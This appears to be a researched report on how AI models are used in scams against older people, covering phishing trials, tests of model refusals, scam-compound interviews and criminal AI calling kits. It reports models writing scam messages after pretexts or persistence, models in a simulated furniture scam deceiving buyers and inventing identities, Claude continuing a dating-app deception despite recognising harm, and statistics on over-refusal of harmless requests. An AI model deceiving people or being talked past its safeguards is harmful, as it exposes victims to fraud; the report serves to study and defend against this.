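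The matching 54% click rates are also weaker evidence that the AI and expert emails were equally effective than they seem. With about 25 people in each group, the result is compatible with the AI emails being better or worse than the experts' by more than 25 percentage points. In addition, a formatting error displayed the link in an expanded form in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked, compared with 38% (five of 13) of those who received the other expert emails. If the error attracted clicks, correctly formatted expert emails may be less effective than the AI emails.

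However, the trial compared a model that used detailed personal information with experts who used much less. The AI emails drew on each person's own projects and interests, while the experts wrote an email broad enough to fit many research interests. About 40% of people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

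The researchers did the AI system's job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per person, most of it spent on research. The AI system did the same work for about four cents. The small groups leave some uncertainty about persuasion, but the difference in cost is large enough that it is hard to doubt.

### Personalised phishing at scale

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), ran a far larger trial in which the human writer and the models had the same information. They sent simulated phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The researchers could link about half of the employees' email addresses to information about them online. Language models wrote personalised emails to most of these employees, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing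 wrote to 100 of them, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Other employees received a generic email, written either by a person or by a model.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

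(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails because it divides those clicks by emails sent.)

Whether a person or a model wrote the generic emails made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues summarise earlier trials with similar results. In one, with 9,129 recipients at a university, AI-written emails could be as effective as human-written ones. In another, with 36,699 recipients at three organisations, AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing.

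The human expert's personalised emails clearly outperformed the AI's, even though the expert had only seven minutes per target. The size of the gap is less certain. One person wrote all 100 emails, and a typical scammer may be less talented. The researchers also ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, partly to protect employees' privacy. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles, so a stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap.

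Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ in other ways, such as having inactive accounts. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information. Roughly 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

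More information about the target did not make the emails work better. About 12% of employees with little or moderate public information clicked on the AI-personalised email, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. The researchers found that models given more material paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details. People with a large public profile may also be warier, though they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails.

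The trial has no data on age, and few university employees are likely to be past retirement age. The university had trained its employees to recognise phishing and told them that a test was coming, so the same emails might deceive more people elsewhere.

### More persuasive, or only cheaper?

These trials give little reason to think that AI text persuades people better than a skilled human writer. Generic AI emails did about as well as generic human ones. Personalised AI emails tied with the experts' email in a small trial where the AI had more information, but did less than half as well in a large trial where both had the same information. However, all the trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI emails had been improving quickly. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% in a study the year before. A trial with current models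 might find that the human advantage has disappeared.

The evidence that AI is cheaper is much stronger. In the German trial, the human expert spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails that produced 24 clicks, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI system's emails needed no human writer and cost about 30 cents per click. They were less persuasive per message, but 330 people clicked.

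Even if AI only makes personalised messages cheaper, the messages people receive may still become more persuasive. A criminal would rarely spend half an hour researching a pensioner with modest savings, so that pensioner used to get the same generic email as everyone else. At three cents a message, the criminal can afford to personalise every email. For most targets, the right comparison is therefore between an AI-personalised email and a generic one, and the German trial found that the AI-personalised emails got more clicks.

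No one knows whether older adults would see the same increase. The emails in the California trial were close to generic. The example Heiding and Lermen published contains nothing personal except a space for the recipient's name. The German system used information it found by searching for people's work email addresses, and many retired people no longer have one. Criminals could use other sources, such as social media posts or the lists of older people's details that brokers sell, but none of these trials tested emails based on them.

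It is also unclear how much money the extra clicks would bring in. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to a payment, so they based their profit calculations on figures from legitimate online sales, where the median conversion rate is 2.35%. At that rate, a scammer would need more than 40 clicks per payment on average. The rate for older adults could be much higher or lower.

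A click on one link is also poor evidence that a model can keep a victim's trust throughout an investment or romance scam. In the Chicago experiment, the agents' calls convinced 94 of the 644 people they tried to reach, or about 15%, while emails drew clicks from fewer than 4% of recipients. Live conversation was more effective, but until recently it required a person for every call.

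## Will AI models write scams aimed at older people?

In 2025, the main AI chatbots mostly refused to write a scam when the user admitted it was one, but often wrote it when the user persisted or gave a respectable reason. In 2026 tests of newer models, one refused to take part in a simulated scam all 120 times, while five others took part every time.

### The 240-answer test

Alongside their email trial with older volunteers, Heiding and Lermen tested how readily six models from 2025 would write scam messages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek Chat V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

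Each model received 40 requests, ten of each of four kinds: open requests for phishing aimed at older people, requests with a claimed legitimate purpose, requests for a suspicious message with no mention of a crime, and attempts to override the model's safety training. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scam text least often. Each of the other four models wrote it for at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind.

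Ten requests of each kind are too few to measure precisely how often a model helps. If a model helps with seven out of ten, its true assistance rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval). A model that refused all ten could still have a true rate as high as 28%. Measuring a 70% rate to within five percentage points would take more than 300 requests of each kind.

The "at least 70%" also describes each model's worst result across the four kinds of request, so chance variation can make a model look weaker than it is. A model with a 50% chance of helping with any request would have a 53% chance of helping with seven or more out of ten for at least one kind. The requests weren't fully independent, because the researchers had another model produce variations on the ones they wrote.

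Heiding and Lermen also report that several models helped with nearly every request of certain kinds. This finding is more reliable, since helping with ten out of ten requests would imply a true rate of at least 72%. The test is good evidence that some leading models of 2025 had large gaps in their refusals, but it doesn't reliably show which of the four was worst.

Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers. It had to count an answer as help if it contained a phishing message, even one labelled as educational, and as a refusal if it offered advice on avoiding fraud instead. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" would have misclassified many of these answers. But the paper doesn't report any comparison between the judge's verdicts and those of human readers. With only ten answers of each kind per model, one wrong verdict changes a rate by ten percentage points.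 Google also made one of the six models being judged, which may have biased the verdicts.

Later studies did compare AI judges with people. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) found that a model's verdicts on simulated scam conversations matched a human coder's in 94 of 100 cases. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) had a model score how usable each answer would be to a criminal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts. If the judge in the 2025 test disagreed with people as often as Squire's did, a person would disagree with about 14 of its 240 verdicts. That could make small differences between models unreliable, but it's unlikely to have created the large ones.

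### The consumer chatbots

The 240 requests went directly to the models through the interfaces that software developers use. Most people use a chatbot app or website, where the company may add instructions and filters. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, describes three layers of safeguards: filters check the request, the model decides how to respond, and more filters check the response before the user sees it.

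In 2025, Reuters reporters tried to get phishing emails for older people from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Most of the chatbots refused obviously fraudulent requests, but despite the extra safeguards in the consumer versions, all six wrote deceptive messages after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek also produced fake tax demands and bank alerts, and gave advice on running a scam campaign from start to finish.

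The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then agreed to it a few minutes later in a new chat. According to the version of the article that Carrier Management republished, ChatGPT and Meta AI did much the same with another request, which Claude and Gemini refused every time. Gemini refused one journalist but helped another who made a similar request the same day.

This happens because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A rate based on one attempt per request therefore understates how often a persistent user can get help. If a model had a 30% chance of helping on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, a user who tried five times would have an 83% chance of getting help at least once.

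The Reuters tests show that anyone with a little patience could get these messages from a mainstream chatbot in 2025. They can't be used to estimate how often a typical scammer would have succeeded, because Reuters did not publish how many attempts its reporters made, and the reporters were looking for cases where safeguards failed. A chatbot that refused nine times and helped once would still have given them an example to print.

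After Reuters told Google what Gemini had written, the company said it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, but it declined to describe the changes.

### Text that is harmful only when someone uses it

Suppose a user asks for a short note in which a grandchild tells a grandparent that he is in trouble and needs money quickly. A scammer could send it to a stranger, but a real grandchild could send the same note to his grandmother, perhaps because he is embarrassed and can't find the words himself.

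Heiding and Lermen included requests of this type, and their judge counted a model as having failed if it wrote the message. They also say that a message's intention generally can't be determined from its content alone, because malicious and legitimate messages can have the same form. They mean this as a warning about phishing-detection software, but it applies equally to a model deciding whether to write the message.

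A model that has only the text to go on must either refuse honest users or help some dishonest ones. Better training can't remove this choice, because the text doesn't show whether the user is honest. Training can only help the model make better use of other evidence. A user who asks for 50 versions of the note with a blank for the name is probably not a grandchild, and one who has just asked how to collect money without being traced may be planning fraud.

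Results from Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that models are worse at recognising scams than more technical crimes. The researchers asked models for help with identity theft, romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives, sometimes stating a criminal purpose and sometimes making the request sound innocent. They scored answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task with almost no human direction).

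When the request stated a criminal purpose, the average score for usable material was 1.17 for identity theft, close to complete refusal. Romance scams scored 1.46 and executive impersonation 1.62. Innocent wording made the most difference for identity theft, raising its score to 1.89. The researchers' explanation is that the line between legitimate and harmful help is less clear when the request concerns persuasion. A request for a warm message to someone lonely doesn't look suspicious in itself, unlike a request to exploit a security flaw.

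### Should models refuse more?

The argument for more refusals is that an honest user who is refused loses a few minutes, while an older person who is scammed can lose a lifetime's savings. Willner told Reuters that models should decline requests for phishing emails. He also said that, to keep their products competitive, companies balance refusing too much against refusing too little.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. If he is right, competition will probably lead to too few refusals, because customers frustrated by refusals can switch to another chatbot, while scam victims have no such influence because they were never customers. Heiding and Lermen suggest that governments could make AI companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. That would give companies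 a reason to consider victims' losses, though it could also lead them to refuse anything that looks remotely like a scam.

However, stricter models would also refuse more people who have honest reasons to want a convincing scam message, such as fraud-prevention trainers, novelists, and families who want to show a parent what to look out for. Heiding and Lermen needed chatbots to write phishing emails for their own trial. These refusals may stop little fraud if criminals can easily get the text elsewhere.

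Models sometimes refuse honest users, and the rate varies widely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of harmless requests the company had designed to look difficult, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Anthropic traced the difference mainly to requests with long explanations. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed justification as a sign of deceit, so honest users could make a refusal more likely by explaining more.

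Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, accepted users' innocent or professional explanations more readily than Opus 4.6 did, which made it more willing to provide detailed content.

Readers can estimate the trade-off from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model and its safety tests. The company tested the model with and without the standing instructions it adds on its consumer website.

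| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the website's instructions | 5.33% | 0% |
| With the website's instructions | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The instructions prevented about 49 harmful answers for every 1,000 harmful requests and caused three to four wrongful refusals for every 1,000 harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in ten were harmful, the instructions would prevent more harmful answers than they caused wrongful refusals, but if only one in 1,000 were, they would wrongly refuse about 70 harmless requests for each harmful answer they prevented.

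These rates combine 16 policy areas, so they don't show how the model handles fraud. Most of the requests were also clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A request for a note from a grandchild is not clearly either, so refusing it would probably deny help to more honest users for each scam prevented than refusing a clearly harmful request would.

The case for refusing to write a short, ambiguous message is weak. The grandchild and the scammer can each write a few sentences without help, so a refusal hinders neither of them much. It matters more to people who couldn't write the text alone, who include honest immigrants as well as criminals who speak no English. The case for refusing is much stronger when the user states a fraudulent purpose or the conversation reveals one, because a refusal then affects few honest people.

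### What system cards and newer tests report

Developers have since replaced all six models in the 2025 test. Their own reports on the newer models describe improvement but give few figures for fraud. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it is working as an agent (able to use tools and take actions) and a user asks it to commit fraud. The overview also reports fewer unnecessary refusals, but it gives no numbers for either improvement.

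Anthropic describes one romance-scam test of Claude Opus 4.7 in more detail. The simulated user began with ordinary questions about a dating profile and gradually moved towards inventing a career that would win a victim's trust. Opus 4.7 helped with the ordinary profile, then refused three differently worded requests for the false identity. In its third refusal, it described how the requests had changed since the start of the conversation.

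This example shows how a longer conversation can provide evidence of intent that a single message lacks, though one example can't give a rate. Models don't always use that evidence well. According to Anthropic, reviewers of Claude Fable 5.1 found that, across several kinds of harm, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

In an independent test, Mai and colleagues collected 20,088 graded answers from 14 models released in 2024 and 2025. The questions covered each stage of a crime, from planning and research to avoiding detection. Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or contained only generic information, while 5.6% included material that a criminal could use immediately.

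Those results aren't directly comparable with the much less reassuring 70% assistance rates from the 240-answer test, because the two tests measured different things. Heiding and Lermen asked for one short message, which any fluent model can write, and checked whether the model wrote it. Many of Mai and colleagues' questions required technical knowledge or a detailed plan, and a vague answer scored low even if the model had been willing to help. In addition, more than half of the model settings they tested were versions of Claude, including the one that gave the least usable help, so 88.5% isn't a fair average for the models available to criminals.

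The study included two open-weight models that other people had retrained to remove refusals. About 22.5% of their answers contained ready-to-use material, four times the overall rate. This suggests that refusals limited what the ordinary models provided more than lack of ability did. More than three-quarters of the altered models' answers still contained no ready-to-use material, though one of the two was a small model from 2024.

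### When the model talks to the victim

Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested ten models in November 2026 by having them carry out a scam. Each model played a person who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions described the seller's job without calling it a scam. Another copy of the same model played the buyer, whose character ranged from trusting to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations.

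The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%.

| Model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
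| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging these models by refusals alone would be misleading. Kimi refused or warned the buyer more often than Opus did, yet its buyers paid four times as often. Opus usually continued the conversation and agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which would defeat a scam but still suit an honest seller. A scammer who asks a model for a written message can delete any safety advice before sending it, but he has less chance to remove such protections when the model conducts the conversation itself.

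The buyer paid in 76% of conversations with open-weight models and 40% of those with closed models, which are available only as hosted services. But much of that gap comes from Grok's 120 refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, also closed, produced about as many payments as the open-weight models Nemotron and Qwen.

A model that runs the whole conversation has much more evidence of how its words will be used than one that writes a single note. For example, the seller insists on payment before delivery and discourages the buyer from collecting the furniture. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam. The buyer paid in 133 of these and did not pay in the other 339. Claude Sonnet 5.5 justified one such sale in its reasoning by writing, "I do intend to deliver", though it had no furniture. Squire concludes that these models judged their own honesty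 when they should have considered the risk to the buyer.

Guarded buyers, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid in 21% of the conversations in which a model played the seller, compared with 87% to 92% for other buyers. But some models invented an identity. Kimi gave a made-up phone number to 16 guarded buyers, and all 16 paid. Asking a stranger for a name and number before sending money may therefore give an older person little protection unless they can check the answers independently.

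The 61% doesn't predict how often real people would pay. The buyers were models that Squire had instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. Because the same model played both parts, a high payment rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Some sellers, particularly Opus and Kimi, also suspected a test, which may have made them behave slightly better than in real use. The results better show which models will take part when a user asks them to.

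They also show how quickly a refusal test goes out of date. Grok 4 was one of the four models that Heiding and Lermen found willing to help with at least 70% of one kind of request, while Grok 4.7 refused everything in the furniture test. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two that helped least, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 collected 78 payments. The tasks differed too much to show whether either developer's models had become safer overall. A model's score on one kind of scam doesn't reliably predict its score on another kind, or how the next version will score.

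None of these newer tests is about older victims. The buyers in the furniture test had no stated age, and Mai and colleagues' romance scenario involved adults on dating sites. Current models may be more careful when a request mentions a pensioner or a grandparent, since that makes a scam easier to recognise. But a scammer doesn't need to mention the victim's age, and many messages that deceive older people would work on anyone.

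## What do criminals use AI for, and do account bans stop them?

Scam compounds use AI mostly for routine work, such as translating, drafting messages and filling in the details of a false identity. People still hold most of the conversations and take the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have banned accounts belonging to several criminal groups, but neither company has published evidence that a ban reduced victims' losses.

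### Inside a scam compound

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance and investment scams, mainly in Southeast Asian compounds. Of these, 115 had done the lowest-level work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

They described a romance scam that turns into an investment scam. Workers message huge numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and soon drop everyone except those who have money and seem lonely or trusting. They write to the remaining targets for weeks or months, posing as someone attractive, wealthy and self-made. Once a target trusts this persona, the worker hands the conversation to senior staff, who persuade the target to put money into a fake trading platform. One worker had heard that a copy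 of such a platform cost a little over $200.

Most of the labour in a scam compound goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them made first contact or built trust. The other 13% persuaded targets to pay, laundered money, ran the technology or managed the others. One division can't represent the whole industry, but a tool that saves time on conversation would probably help a scam compound more than it would help a grandparent scam that relies on runners to collect cash.

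### What the workers use AI for

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The interviewees aren't a random sample, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. But ChatGPT is unlikely to be rare in the compounds if all 34 used it.

The workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rewrite rough drafts in the voice of a particular kind of person, and draft replies based on the chat so far. They copied text into the chatbot and pasted its answers back into the conversation. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as generating variations on an opening message or using AI replies so that one worker could answer several targets at once.

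Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, described the same routine in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. He targeted American estate agents by posing as a rich investor, such as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer, and used ChatGPT for the local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or house prices in an American town, he pasted in the question and sent back the answer. Reuters could not verify his whole account, but it matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

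A young man on his first trip abroad was working from a day-by-day scam script that his bosses had written, and he used AI to answer questions the script didn't cover. This may widen the pool of people gangs can exploit, because a worker no longer needs good English or any knowledge of the role.

Some compounds use specialised software instead of an ordinary chatbot. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats, examined two software suites that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One, KT Smart Translation, offers more than 100 languages through four services that run on language models. It also has a role-play chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, that users can load with knowledge of a particular industry. The other, 007TG, gathers conversations from 15 messaging and social media platforms into one window and generates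 automatic replies. C4ADS found ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude among the models in these products.

The sellers advertised both suites to Chinese companies that wanted customers abroad, and a legitimate exporter could use most of the features. C4ADS infers that the sellers probably had scammers in mind, based on how they marketed the tools and hid their ownership.

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil used software of this kind after traffickers took him to Myanmar, according to *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (Associated Press, 2026). He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, so most presumably received little more than an opening message.

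Criminals also use AI to fake the evidence that makes a scam believable. A network in Poipet, Cambodia, generated fake passports, legal notices and trading screens, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues used face-swapping software in short video calls meant to prove that the invented person was real. In another case, from OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), scammers wrote an entire discussion of trades between half a dozen supposed members of a WhatsApp investment group, translated it from Chinese in one block, and showed it to people who joined.

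Scam-centre managers also use AI. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its staff asked it about the criminal penalties for online fraud. One product in the 007TG suite takes random screenshots of employees' desktops and uses AI models to analyse their behaviour. In a compound where supervisors beat people who miss their targets, such software could make forced labourers easier to control, a harm that wouldn't appear in any count of fraud losses.

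OpenAI concluded in 2025 that most of the scammers it had caught were using AI to carry out old methods faster. The interviews support that, but they don't establish how much extra money AI brings in. A Burmese man told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once and made them trust him more, but this is one worker's impression. The Associated Press reports, based on an analysis of cryptocurrency payments, that scammers who bought the two software suites took in tens of millions of dollars. They might have earned much of it without AI, since compounds were already profitable when workers typed every message themselves.

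### Could AI replace the workers?

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to find out whether AI could build trust on its own. Each of 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, both of whom the researchers presented as people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and another model for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The agent made small typing errors and paused before answering. Both partners followed plans adapted from real scam manuals.

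On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI partner's requests and 18% of the human's. They also reported trusting the AI partner more. One called it a very good listener, and most sent it at least twice as many messages as they sent the human.

The app result is weaker than the percentages make it look. About ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, and the difference would be significant on a standard statistical test only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The two apps also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. The result for trust is statistically stronger, but the human partners were university staff, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. The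 experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep a stranger's trust for a week, but not that it would outperform a scam compound.

It also provides little evidence about older adults, because most volunteers came from a university community and the paper doesn't report separate results for the volunteers over 65. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

After the experiment, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It might also mean that the signs were visible to anyone who had a reason to look. If so, warning people that an online friend could be a machine would help some of them, but not those whose online friend is a real person in a scam compound.

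None of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to hold the conversations. They also said managers left the final request for money to their most skilled people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

Two cases from 2026 come closer to automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one, which it calls "Date Bait". Social media advertisements sent young Indonesian men to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked what kind of woman they wanted to meet, then passed them to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT took over, with some replies automated. Each man had to pay for a series of "missions", and staff estimated daily how much more they could take from him.

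In the other, much larger case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised everyone on them as human, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and bought coins to continue. The studio also paid human workers, mainly to handle the video calls and social media follows that convinced users the apps were real.

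This operation shows that a model can hold romantic conversations with thousands of people at once and make money from them. But the users paid for more messages, and Anthropic gives no figures for what they lost. An investment scam depends on a few people handing over very large sums, and neither case shows AI alone persuading someone to do that.

### Criminal calling kits

Criminals also sell AI services to one another. In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for scammers. By 2026, security companies had found kits that make phone calls.

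Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The criminal uses it to send an email that looks like a security alert and contains a phone number. When the target calls, a person or an AI agent answers, says that someone has tried to get into the account, and asks for a six-digit verification code. Meanwhile, a fake login page can collect the target's password. ATHR comes with these pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft, AOL and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

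The seller probably expects buyers to make money and has some way to collect a share, since a 10% commission would otherwise not be worth charging. The launderer in the Dominican grandparent scam allegedly kept about the same percentage. If the AI agent works, the buyer gets the equivalent of a staffed phone line for that commission, without needing trained callers.

It is unclear whether ATHR is effective. Its dashboard showed 243 interactions when Abnormal AI recorded it, but the company doesn't say how many involved the AI agent or led to a theft, and it gives no victims' ages or losses. Abnormal AI sells protection against this kind of email, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat seem serious, though the screenshots do show a working product.

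Group-IB, another cybersecurity company, investigated Balonx Sistema, a kit that criminals rent to steal from customers of Mexican banks. A single user pays 3,000 pesos a week, about $170, and an office with up to eight extra accounts pays twice that. The operator left code exposed online, so Group-IB could see how the kit worked.

Balonx has a separate calling module named CallFlow. OpenAI's Whisper turns the target's speech into text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini composes a reply. A voice from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, then reads the reply aloud as a bank employee called Carolina. An OpenAI voice is the backup. The system can make 30 calls at once by default.

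Carolina doesn't need to sound like anyone the target knows, so a consent check at a voice-cloning company would probably not affect a scam like this one.

Group-IB counted more than 1,100 people whose details Balonx had stolen since October 2025, but it links them to the phishing kit, not AI calls. Group-IB describes CallFlow as an "active development project". Its control panel contained campaigns against several banks and a list of phone numbers, which suggests that someone was using it or preparing to. Group-IB says most victims could not tell Carolina from a human caller, but reports no test of this. The findings are therefore good evidence that criminals are building AI calling tools, but much weaker evidence of what they have stolen with them.

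### Why criminals use hosted models

Criminals could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can watch them or close an account. Yet the workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, and the developer of CallFlow chose commercial services for the conversation and the voice. (OpenAI publishes Whisper's weights, so criminals can run that part privately.)

The way this evidence is collected may exaggerate the preference for hosted models. OpenAI's threat reports can cover only people who use OpenAI's models. A forced labourer knows the name of the chatbot on his screen, but may not know which model runs inside his employer's software. A gang that runs its own open-weight model might never appear in any report. The interviews and the exposed code are better evidence than the providers' reports because they mostly revealed hosted models even though they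 could have revealed open-weight ones.

Criminals seem to choose hosted models more for convenience than for superior ability. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Okindo's colleagues used whatever OpenAI offered for free. Current open-weight models can do similar work, as they did in Squire's simulated furniture scam. But an open-weight model needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, while a worker can open a free chatbot on his first day.

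Refusals also do little to drive scammers away, because scammers mostly ask for translation, small talk and answers about house prices, requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Okindo's questions about American towns, for example, could have come from someone planning to move there.

Managers in the compounds had another reason to prefer American chatbots: they feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told workers to avoid Chinese ones. That fear makes sense for a service hosted in China, but much less for a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model such as DeepSeek or Qwen, which the gang could run without sending anything to its maker. Managers may not make that distinction.

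Criminals' choice of hosted models shows that they find them at least slightly more attractive than the alternatives under current enforcement, but not how much worse off they would be without them. If convenience is the main attraction, a strict provider could create one-time extra work for a compound that has its own software team, and perhaps lasting difficulty for a small gang that doesn't. Some suppliers are already prepared to switch. For example, the worker-monitoring product in the 007TG suite combined more than 20 models from American, French and Chinese developers.

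Driving criminals off a hosted model also means losing information about them. While they use it, the provider can read what they type, learn which scams they are running and warn the companies that carry their messages. A provider that discovers a scam network therefore has some reason to watch before it acts, though victims may lose money each day it waits.

### How providers find scammers

Monitoring has to catch what refusals miss, but a filter that reads one message at a time has the same difficulty as the model. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can add to their products on 250 conversations from the trust-building part of a romance scam. A language model wrote the conversations, and human experts checked a sample. None of the filters correctly identified any of the conversations as a scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 98% of fake tax demands in the same test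 but failed on the romance conversations because the messages were friendly. OpenAI's filter flagged about 19% of the romance conversations, but each time over a harmless remark, in one case labeling affectionate teasing as harassment.

The other two filters mainly screen for abusive language, so their failure isn't surprising. The test also doesn't measure what a provider can detect with all its data. A whole account, or many linked accounts, provides far more evidence. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and that nothing in a single chat revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users revealed a serious illness, but carried on. It was much harder to find an innocent explanation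 for one operator running thousands of characters on apps that promised real people.

Scam compounds can also reveal themselves by using AI for office work. Someone linked to "Date Bait" asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". People in the Poipet network used it to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and to write job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas. OpenAI doesn't say whether such details led it to either group, but they would help an investigator distinguish a scam compound from someone writing genuine love letters.

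Providers also depend on outside help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists tips from partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools and enforcement staff. WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI in the Poipet case. In a 2025 case, scammers happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

| Operation | Reported by | Targets | Scale, according to the provider | How the provider found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
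| Poipet network | OpenAI, July 2026 | No group named | Possibly hundreds of targets | Lead from WhatsApp |
| "Date Bait" | OpenAI, February 2026 | Young men in Indonesia | Possibly hundreds of targets at a time | No explanation |
| "False Witness" | OpenAI, February 2026 | People who had already lost money to fraud | Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars | No explanation |
| Dating apps | Anthropic, September 2026 | American app users | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | No explanation |

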